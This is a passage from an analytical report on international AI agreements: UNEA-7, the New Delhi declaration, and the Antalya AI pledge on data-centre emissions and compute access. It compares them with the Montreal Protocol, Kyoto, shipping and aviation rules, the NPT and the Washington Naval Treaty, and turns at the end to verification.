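The European Union co-sponsored the resolution with Armenia, so it had a reason to present the outcome favourably. In the Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025), officials concede that the adopted version was less ambitious than the proposed one but maintain that UNEP now has a clear mandate. The Council's *Assessment of UNEA-7* says much the same and adds that the EU secured some important references in the preamble.

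The mandate may still be useful. The request does not stop UNEP from studying the whole life cycle, since chip factories and discarded servers clearly have environmental impacts. But Kenya did not get governments to agree that a full account should include them. In *Negotiations through the Eyes of Experts*, Nikitin and Solntsev, two lawyers at a Russian research centre, expect UNEP's report to become the basis for further action by the Assembly. Russia was among the governments that had wanted the life-cycle wording removed.

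The technical standard-setters had less difficulty. ITU's L.1801, which covers the life cycle, came into force two months after the diplomats deleted their mention of it. The two are not fully comparable, because a method that companies can choose to use commits governments to less than a political statement about what ought to be counted. Still, the contrast fits the prediction that agreeing on how to count is easier than agreeing on what follows from the count.

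Dialogue Earth reported that the United States was absent from many of the Assembly's discussions. On the last day its delegation dissociated itself from every resolution and decision, including the one on AI, and criticised "bloated multilateralism" and "climate change theater". The objection applied to the whole meeting, so it is weak evidence of what the US government thought of AI standards in particular. But the other delegations did not gain American support by weakening the text.

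### Access at New Delhi and the UN

The next AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, gave more prominence to access. India presented it as the first in the series in a developing country, and 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration. The United States, Britain and China were all among them, so the declaration had much broader support from the leading AI powers than the Paris statement did.

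The provisions on compute were similarly mild. The declaration refers to a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework for widening access to the basic resources AI needs. No country promised to share its chips, rent them out at a set price or help others pay for them. At the summit, companies announced large investments in Indian data centres, which will add to India's capacity but won't give anyone else a right to use it.

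The United States had refused the Paris statement a year earlier, and it probably supported this declaration because of what the text left out. Wider use of AI suits a government that wants to sell American chips, cloud services and models abroad, but a guaranteed allocation could reduce those sales or limit the government's freedom to restrict them. Four months after endorsing the declaration, the United States still suddenly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models.

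In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with a 40-member scientific panel. It scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can discuss there how to close the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, and the co-chairs then summarise the discussion. The meetings give countries with little compute a regular chance to be heard, but the arrangement includes no treaty or fund.

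The General Assembly also confined both the Dialogue and the panel to non-military uses of AI. That made them easier to accept, but neither can address military rivalry, where governments are least willing to hold back. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. American support in New Delhi evidently did not extend to giving the UN a larger role.

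### The Antalya pledge

AI was not on the formal agenda at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. A conference official told Schonhardt that no country had proposed it. Adding a contentious subject to talks that require consensus can take years, and some climate advocates doubt that data centres should be a priority. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centre emissions could double by 2035 to about 350 million tonnes, roughly what the United Kingdom emits in a year.

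COP31's Turkish presidency and ITU wrote the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which governments, companies, cities, research bodies and campaign groups could all sign. Signatories commit to four kinds of action and can choose from the examples listed under each.

| Action | Examples | What the signatory can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Power and build AI infrastructure sustainably | More low-emission electricity, efficient cooling, appropriate sharing of grid costs | How much clean power to use and by when |
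| Design, manage or buy AI responsibly | Use recognised environmental standards; reuse and recycle hardware | Which standards to follow, and for which systems |
| Support measurement and reporting | Help build the capacity to assess AI's impacts; share results and data | Whether to publish its own figures |
| Strengthen support for AI used in climate action | Money, training, data and "enhanced and equitable access to computing capacity" | How much to give, and to whom |

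The first action allows emissions to grow. Suppose a country's data centres use 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, 40% of it from clean sources. If they grow to 8 TWh and the clean share rises to 60%, the country has done what the pledge suggests, but its use of electricity from other sources has risen from 1.2 to 3.2 TWh.

Türkiye's own plans show that this is a practical concern. Its industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, told the conference that the country aims for at least 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity coming from low-carbon sources under long-term contracts, Anadolu Agency reported. If 1 gigawatt ran continuously and only just met the 60% target, the other 40% would be about 3.5 TWh a year. Generating that from gas, at about 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, would emit about 1.4 million tonnes a year.

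The fourth action brings compute access into a climate agreement, but only to help developing countries with tasks such as forecasting floods, managing electricity grids or planning for drought. Like an allocation reserved for hospitals or universities, this access would not bring a new competitor into the AI race, and it would mainly benefit the people who get better forecasts.

The signatories agree that these aims "create no new obligations". They will carry out the aims in line with national laws, including laws on sharing and disclosing data, so a government that keeps data-centre figures secret could continue to do so.

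An annex for countries lists firmer options from which each government can choose. A government can start asking AI providers to disclose their energy use and environmental impact, compile a national inventory of emissions from information technology that would eventually include AI, or adopt purchasing rules for data centres and hardware. The strongest option is to gradually require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. Governments that choose these options express an interest in writing them into their laws, policies and procurement rules over time. The pledge is voluntary, but a national law based on it would be binding.

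The text invites signatories to review their collective progress at each COP from 2027 to 2030. This is a weaker test than the individual reviews in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and even those did not reliably raise contributions. A collective review could show an encouraging total without identifying a signatory that had done nothing. Yearly reviews are also infrequent for such a fast-growing industry. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would more than triple before the first review.

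The World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation, said the pledge was heading in the right direction but its measures were inadequate. In the institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), published three weeks before the launch, its chief data and AI officer, Evan Tachovsky, objected that the pledge had no accountability mechanisms to change what countries and companies do, no commitments to consult communities near data centres, and no safeguards for their water and air. He wanted clean power, compulsory disclosure of energy and water use, and a rule that companies pay for their own grid upgrades. The pledge refers only to "appropriately allocating" grid costs.

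ITU (2026) calls the launch the start of "a broader engagement process", in which signatories will identify where they need more guidance and use ITU's standards to measure their footprint. It also expects the yearly reviews to ensure accountability, which is generous given that they include no individual assessment or penalty. There is still a reasonable case for starting with an open pledge. It does not need the consent of Saudi Arabia or Russia, whose opposition was enough to remove the life cycle from the resolution in Nairobi, and a company can join even if its government will not. A voluntary scheme can also give people practice with a measurement method before money depends on the result.

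### Who signed, and who has the compute

That case depends on the right companies and governments joining, and few of them have. By the morning of the launch, 16 November, the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to the minister quoted by Anadolu Agency. That is an average of 3.4 commitments per endorser, though the total doesn't measure how demanding they are. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (bdnews24, 2026) reported 90 endorsements at the launch, only nine of them from countries. Of those nine, South Korea was the only significant user of AI, and the rest were small countries. Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse the pledge.

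Neither the American nor the Chinese government was on the list of signatories, although the two countries account for more than four-fifths of the AI computing power added since 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own most of the world's AI computing power, were also absent. Alibaba's signature is useful because the company is a major cloud provider from one of the two main rivals. But the pledge does not require it to cut back the investment plan that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cite as evidence of a race.

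The American companies' absence is harder to explain than their government's. The United States has stayed away from the climate talks for two years running, and Trump has championed rapid AI expansion and the use of fossil fuels. But the companies did not need his permission to sign, and a pledge with no obligations would have placed little direct burden on them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to bdnews24's requests for comment. They may have wanted to avoid annoying the administration or making a promise that campaigners could later quote against them. Some may join later, since ITU is still talking to large technology companies and will keep the pledge open until COP32 at the end of 2027.

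Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% from the 2019 level by 2030. This target is more precise than anything in the four actions because it has a number, a baseline and a date. But it limits emissions per unit of electricity rather than total emissions. If Amazon tripled its electricity use between 2019 and 2030, it could meet the target and still emit 5% more from its electricity than in 2019.

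The four main texts differ most in their treatment by the two leading AI powers:

| Text | On footprint | On access | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | Sustainability as a priority; monitoring of energy use | Wider access as a priority | Refused | Signed |
| Environment Assembly resolution, 2025 | A report by UNEP | Partnerships and investment | Dissociated itself | Adopted by consensus |
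| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Efficient use of resources | A voluntary charter | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Antalya pledge, 2026 | Cleaner power and better measurement | Compute for climate projects | Did not sign | Government did not sign; Alibaba did |

The New Delhi declaration fits Barrett's finding that undemanding agreements can attract many countries. The Antalya pledge does not, since it also asks for little but most governments stayed out. Modest demands were therefore not enough, at least in the first week. Countries also need a reason to join, and those with few data centres may have seen none. The United States seems to have stayed out because the pledge was associated with UN climate policy.

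None of these agreements links emissions or access to restraint in AI development. The countries that signed in Paris and New Delhi did not offer one another compute in return for slower or safer development. The Nairobi terms cover studies, data and support for developing countries. In the Antalya pledge, governments and companies promise to use cleaner power for what they build, but they do not promise to build less. These agreements may reduce pollution or widen the use of AI, but their sponsors did not design them to stop a race, and they provide no evidence that such standards would stop one.

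### Whether weak texts become binding

Diplomats often defend a weak first agreement by arguing that a stronger one can follow, and the Environment Assembly's history offers some support for this. In 2022 it adopted a resolution that opened negotiations on a binding treaty to end plastic pollution. Its predecessor, UNEP's Governing Council, spent years on studies and voluntary partnerships to reduce mercury pollution before agreeing in 2009 to negotiate a treaty, the Minamata Convention, which countries adopted in 2013.

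The mercury case is encouraging, but the change came when a powerful opponent, the United States, dropped its resistance to a binding agreement after the Obama administration took office in 2009. The plastics talks had no such reversal. They began with an explicit mandate for a binding treaty but stalled in Geneva in August 2025 because oil-producing countries would not accept limits on production. A stronger resolution in Nairobi might not have led to an AI treaty either, since the countries that objected to the word "lifecycle" could have blocked the next stage.

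Other subjects have never got beyond discussion. The sound management of minerals and metals, which matters to AI because chips and data centres depend on them, has been on the Assembly's agenda since 2019. In December 2025 Colombia wanted to start negotiations on a treaty. Many countries opposed even a working group that might lead to one, according to an assessment by the Council of the European Union. The adopted text provides only for dialogues and specifically rules out a new negotiating track. Nikitin and Solntsev observe that on some other issues, states now reject wording they accepted a few years earlier, so the next text may be even weaker.

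Countries will have their next chances to strengthen the AI texts at the end of 2027, when they hold the first review of the Antalya pledge at COP32 and the Environment Assembly meets from 6 to 10 December. If UNEP has published its report by then, Kenya and the European Union could use it to ask again for reporting over the whole life cycle. They would still need states that opposed this in 2025 to agree.

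National purchasing rules may offer a quicker route, because they need no such agreement. If South Korea wrote the pledge's disclosure option into its procurement rules, an American cloud company would have to report the emissions of any AI service it sold to Korean public bodies, whether or not the company or its government had signed. A group of large customers using the same method could make such reports normal across the industry. Purchasing rules might work for disclosure, since a company can supply the figures and keep the contract. They would be much less likely to limit computing power, because a company that believed it was in a race could give up the Korean contract and keep building.

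## Earlier agreements that limited emissions or arms

States have tried before to limit things that each of them wanted to keep, through agreements on refrigerants, carbon dioxide, nuclear weapons and battleships. The results have been very uneven. Each agreement resembles some part of the proposed AI standards, and most have lasted long enough for researchers to measure what they achieved.

### A chemical with a replacement

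The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members promised to halve their CFC use and, after a 1990 amendment, to end it. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and a Multilateral Fund that pays the added cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to the fund.

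Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer recovers slowly, so changes from one year to the next are a poor guide to the treaty's effect. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the weakest since 1992, but ABC News (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. In a 2009 simulation of a world without controls, Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

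Some of the cuts in CFCs might have happened without the Montreal Protocol. A 1997 study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the cuts made between 1986 and 1989 were consistent with what self-interested countries would have done voluntarily. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a US government estimate that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion by making the cuts alone, at a cost of $21 billion. Industry was also easy to persuade, because a few companies made most CFCs and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. But the 1997 study covers only years before the Protocol's fund for developing countries existed, so it does little to explain why poorer countries followed.

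Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), are strong greenhouse gases, so members are now reducing them too, under the treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

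Atmospheric measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, still exceed reported emissions. At the November meeting members encouraged one another to share HFC-23 data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

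Under the Montreal Protocol, refrigerator makers gave up CFCs and went on making refrigerators. An AI emissions standard could work the same way if it required developers to give up gas-fired electricity but let them keep their models. A limit on computing power or a long delay before release would make them give up some of the product itself, for which no supplier offers a substitute as DuPont did for CFCs. AI's carbon dioxide is also harder to trace than CFC-11 because it is identical to the carbon dioxide from other users of the same power stations.

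### From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries, to bring their combined total about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining a treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified it.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits, but countries could avoid the penalty for exceeding them. A country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes had to cut an extra 13 million in the next period, unless it refused a target for that period or left the treaty. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took on no second target. The amendment that created the second period took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

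All 36 countries that remained in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, according to Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016). Nine of them emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with credits or allowances from elsewhere. Much of the overall fall in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed.

Researchers disagree about how much Kyoto itself reduced emissions. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that a binding target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making its imports, did not fall, because it imported more carbon-intensive goods. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared large emitters that had targets with weighted combinations of countries that did not,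 and found very little evidence that the targets reduced emissions.

A national cap on AI emissions would have the same leakage problem, probably a worse one, because computing is easier to move abroad than a steelworks. A company can rent computing power in another country within days and send its customers the same answers.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledge and review, under which each country sets its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Nearly every country joined, although the United States has left, rejoined and left again. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full and 2.8°C under current policies. Projections were 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of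 the improvement, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the treaty's. By the end of September 2025, only 60 countries had submitted or announced the new targets due that February.

The Paris Agreement is more demanding than the Antalya pledge on AI because it requires each country to publish a target and report on it. It still leaves the gap between promise and delivery that Barrett and Dannenberg found in laboratory experiments. Such a gap is less damaging in climate policy, where half the promised cut still does half the good, than in an AI race, where a rival that carries out only half of a promised pause may win.

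### One industry with its own rules: shipping

Shipping produces around 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). A global rule looks easier to set for shipping than for a whole economy, because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, already has environmental rules covering 97% of the merchant fleet by tonnage, and ports can inspect ships from any country.

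In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which IMO (2025) described as the first measure to combine mandatory emissions limits and pricing across an entire industry. Ships over 5,000 gross tonnes would have to reduce their fuel's emissions per unit of energy. A ship that missed its target would buy "remedial units" from a fund, use surplus units it had saved, or get surplus units from cleaner ships. The fund would reward low-emission ships and help poorer countries.

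The draft set two targets for the emissions intensity of fuel, each with its own price. For 2028, the easier target was 4% below the 2008 average and the stricter one was 17% below it. A shipping company that emitted 100,000 tonnes using fuel of average 2008 intensity would pay $380 a tonne for the 4,000 tonnes above the easier target and $100 a tonne for the 13,000 tonnes between the two targets. It would pay $2.82 million in total, or about $28 for each tonne it emitted.

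Countries approved the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in April by 63 votes to 16. The majority included China, India, Japan and the EU countries, according to gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year*. Before the October meeting to formally adopt the framework, the United States threatened its supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions and port levies, according to SpaceDaily. Countries then voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*. States with well over half the world's shipping tonnage had changed position since April, according to a Lloyd's List count cited in Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework*.

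The extra year did not produce agreement. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at the next session, in spring 2026, which IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) presented as progress. But when the committee met again from 30 November to 4 December, it did not hold the planned vote. It approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes:

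| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline approved in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two, with figures for each year to 2035 | One at first, splitting into two later; no figures or date for the split |
| A ship that misses its target | Uses surplus units or pays into the fund | May also invest in green shipping projects and keep the returns |
| Earliest start of the rules | 2027 | 2029, with compliance from 2030 |

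The investment option came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and it could allow companies to profit from missing their targets. Negotiators will take up the text in April 2027, and the adjourned adoption session can reopen no earlier than 15 October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. The American threats continued, with the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission again speaking of sanctions on ships and cargo from states that support the rules, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

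In the meantime, shipping's carbon intensity has fallen, by one measure to 33.1% below its 2008 level in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how far total emissions fell or how much the IMO's existing efficiency rules contributed. Biofuels made up only 1.2% of reported fuel.

In this episode the most powerful outsider penalised members, or threatened to, and enough of them gave way. Nordhaus's climate club was meant to work the other way round, with members penalising outsiders. The United States has more leverage over AI than over shipping, because American companies make most of the chips and own most of the data centres. It could use that leverage to enforce an AI standard or to stop other countries from adopting one.

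### One industry with its own rules: aviation

The EU had planned to charge airlines for emissions from all flights to and from its airports, but retreated in 2012 after protests from the United States, China and others. Four years later the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, adopted CORSIA, a much weaker global scheme under which airlines offset the growth in their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. Airlines can also reduce the offsets they owe by using approved fuels.

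The baseline is 85% of 2019 emissions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. If emissions on the covered routes reach 100 when the baseline is 85, the excess is 15% of the total. At present, every airline must then offset 15% of its emissions, even if its own emissions have fallen. An airline that emits a million tonnes needs 150,000 credits. At an assumed $20 a credit, that costs $3 million, or $3 per tonne emitted. Cutting 100,000 tonnes would therefore save the airline only about $300,000 in credits, which is too little to pay for new aircraft.

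*CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026) reports that airlines owed nothing for the 2021–2023 pilot phase because the pandemic reduced flying so much. It also reports that ICAO expects them to owe credits for 100 to 150 million tonnes for 2024–2026, but that only about 41 million eligible credits existed by July 2026. Airlines have until the end of January 2028 to obtain the rest. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, argues in *Flying blind* that most available credits do not represent real reductions. If so, airlines could comply fully and still do very little to reduce emissions.

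Participation in CORSIA has grown, with 130 states confirmed as volunteers by July 2025, and the scheme becomes mandatory for states with larger aviation sectors in 2027. In July 2026, the European Commission concluded that ICAO had not strengthened the scheme and that participating states accounted for less than 70% of international aviation emissions. The Commission proposed charging for flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from central Europe, starting in 2029. GreenAir News pointed out that this limit would exempt flights to the United States, Brazil, India and China. ICAO objected in its *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) that the plan would undermine the only globally harmonised measure.

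The EU's original law probably helped bring about CORSIA, so a large market acting alone can start a global negotiation. But it cannot ensure a strong result, and the weak global scheme then became an argument against stronger regional rules. An AI emissions standard that accepted offsets would restrain spending even less than an ordinary carbon price. At the example CORSIA price of $3 a tonne, Meta would have owed about $27,000 for its largest Llama 3.1 run.

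### Reactors in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the usual model for proposals that offer countries access to AI in exchange for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament in good faith.

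In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined in 1991.

Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect, because a country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by joining. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how willing each country was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on how well their model captures governments' private intentions, which is hard to check.

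American pressure may explain some of the same restraint. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions seem to fail because they are imposed on the few governments determined enough to ignore the threat of them. Countries that depended on the United States mostly gave in before sanctions were imposed or never started a nuclear weapons program. This supports the idea that threatening to withhold chips would work on countries that depend on the United States, but gives less reason to expect it to work on China.

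The civilian nuclear help offered in the bargain can also make weapons programmes more likely. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes and the United States had supplied with heavy water. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found a similar link for some of the IAEA's technical aid.

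Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disputed the broader conclusion, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also draws other governments' attention and gives the country fuel supplies and trade that it could lose. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) helps reconcile the findings by looking only at the most sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs, bomb material or plants to produce that material. Countries that received such assistance were much more likely to acquire weapons.

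Nuclear suppliers can reduce the danger of weapons proliferation by selling reactors and withholding enrichment plants. AI suppliers can similarly sell the use of a finished model instead of handing over chips. But chips that run a hospital's model can also train a different one, and the buyer needs no separate plant that would reveal the change of purpose. Inspections under the NPT also took decades to develop. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while it was a member, and the IAEA sought much wider powers to look for undeclared sites only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

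### Battleships and what navies built instead

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a cap on computing power, because it limited a measurable input. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and, separately, of their aircraft carriers. They stopped most battleship construction for ten years and scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, but a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped total cruiser tonnage for three of the five countries.

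| Tons allowed | Battleships, 1922 | Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Cruisers, 1922 | Cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total | 323,500 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total | 339,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total | 208,850 |
| France, Italy (each) | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total | No total |

The cap on battleships held for more than a decade. US naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, although part of the drop was due to demobilisation after the First World War.

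Competition moved to cruisers almost at once. Many British cruisers of the time displaced 4,000 to 5,000 tons, but navies now built to the 10,000-ton limit. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser numbers at a conference in Geneva in 1927. Ships under 10,000 tons did not count as aircraft carriers, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below that size. The London treaty removed the exemption while the ship was under construction.

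Some navies also cheated on weight. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth. The treaty had no inspectors, and the British measured one of these ships only because an explosion forced it into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The ratio did the most political damage. Japan's naval leaders had wanted 70% of the American battleship tonnage and got 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, but officers treated it as a national humiliation. In partial compensation, the United States and Britain had promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 weakened the political settlement behind the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice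 the old size limit.

Historians disagree about whether the treaty was worthwhile. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) credits its success to the political agreements on Asia and the Pacific that accompanied it, and argues that later talks failed when negotiators treated arms as a technical problem. Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) argues that the limits left the democracies less prepared for war.

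A cap on AI computing would probably shift competition too. A cap that allowed enough computing to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model once would allow enough to train DeepSeek's V3 about eleven times. Developers could also move effort into any stage of development the cap didn't cover. Negotiators would need to revise the cap often, and each revision would give a dissatisfied member another chance to leave.

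A ratio for computing power would be harder to settle than the 1922 ratio for warships. A treaty that froze current shares of recently added computing power, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, would set a ratio of 5 to 0.7. Japan had considered 5 to 3 an insult. Equal shares would require the United States to give up most of its lead or let China catch up, which is dangerous in Gan's model of a pause.

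### How AI compares

Montreal had few producers, available substitutes, a cost to staying out, money for poorer members and a way of noticing breaches. The other agreements lacked at least one of these. AI emissions, model release and compute access meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Emissions standard | Release rule | Access to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes: five companies own most AI computing power | Partly: few developers lead, but open-weight developers follow within months | Yes: few companies can make advanced chips |
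| Substitutes | Clean electricity, where there is enough | Older models or limited access, at the cost of a lead | Rented capacity or finished models, at the cost of independence |
| Penalty for staying out | None yet | Loss of the EU market, for some developers | Loss of chips and cloud services |
| Money for poorer members | No specific sum | Less necessary, since few of them have frontier developers | Mostly fundraising targets |
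| Observable breaches | Partly: electricity meters show use, but not AI's share | Releases are visible; internal use is not | Large data centres are visible; their work is not |

An emissions standard is most like the Montreal Protocol, especially if it regulates the power source and not the amount of computing, but that version is also the least likely to slow a race. A limit on computing power would slow the race, but it resembles the naval treaty, whose members had no substitute for what they gave up.

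Having few producers makes agreement easier, but less so when they are rivals. DuPont and its competitors could all move to new chemicals and keep their markets, and none expected a competitor to use the transition to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments that matter most for AI each fear that the other would do this. They resemble the naval powers of 1922, which reached agreement only after settling some of their political disputes.

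Money would also be a larger obstacle for an AI agreement than for the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's fund costs about $230 million a year, because it pays only the extra cost of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 alone is more than 200 times as large. A similar fund for AI could pay for access to finished models, and perhaps for research computing, but not for a frontier programme in every country that wanted one.

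### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and a comparison of seven agreements covers at most seven of them. Because the successful agreement had nearly all the conditions, it does not show whether trade restrictions mattered more than cheap substitutes, or whether either would have worked alone.

The conditions are partly a product of hindsight. In 1987 the industry was still unsure about the cost and safety of DuPont's substitutes, though they look available now, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that regulation may not have to wait for substitutes to exist. It is also uncertain how far a treaty's terms explain its failure. Japan's government might have abandoned any naval treaty in the 1930s, however well the cruiser clause was drafted.

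States also choose which agreements to sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance often means a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. Kyoto's 36 compliant countries are a fair example of this. A different selection of cases could also lead to a different conclusion. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has almost universal membership but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

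Larger samples reduce some of these problems. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and found that most treaties had failed to produce the intended results, except in trade and finance. The studies cover very different subjects, and weak treaties may be more common where problems are difficult. Hoffman and colleagues found that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice with the potential to improve the results of environmental and security treaties, among others.

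## Whether the standards could be verified and enforced

Enforcement may do more for a treaty than any other design feature, but enforcing a rule requires finding out who has broken it. This is called *verification*, and each of the three standards would need a different kind.

### What someone would have to check

To check an emissions report, an auditor needs electricity readings, fuel records for any generators on site, and records of when and where the power was used. Utilities hold much of this data, so a company can't easily invent it. Dividing the total emissions among particular models is harder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that companies have no generally accepted standard for recording how much computing each project uses, known as compute accounting. Without one, it is harder to audit companies, trace emissions and measure who has access to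 compute, which affects all three standards.

Verifying a release standard requires proof that the developer tested the model it later released and reported the results honestly. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must also establish that nobody has used large amounts of computing without declaring it. An audit of every declared model would miss a dangerous one in an undeclared data centre.

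Delivery of compute is the easiest to check, because a country that expects chips knows whether they have arrived. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses subtler problems: someone may have tampered with the chips, a cloud provider may quietly reduce the quality of its service, or the recipient may resell what it gets. Inspections can address these problems, but they cannot prevent a government from cutting off the service for political reasons, as Washington did in June 2026.

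Harack and colleagues think states could already verify compliance with a deal to share chips, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

### Why an honest emissions report reveals so little

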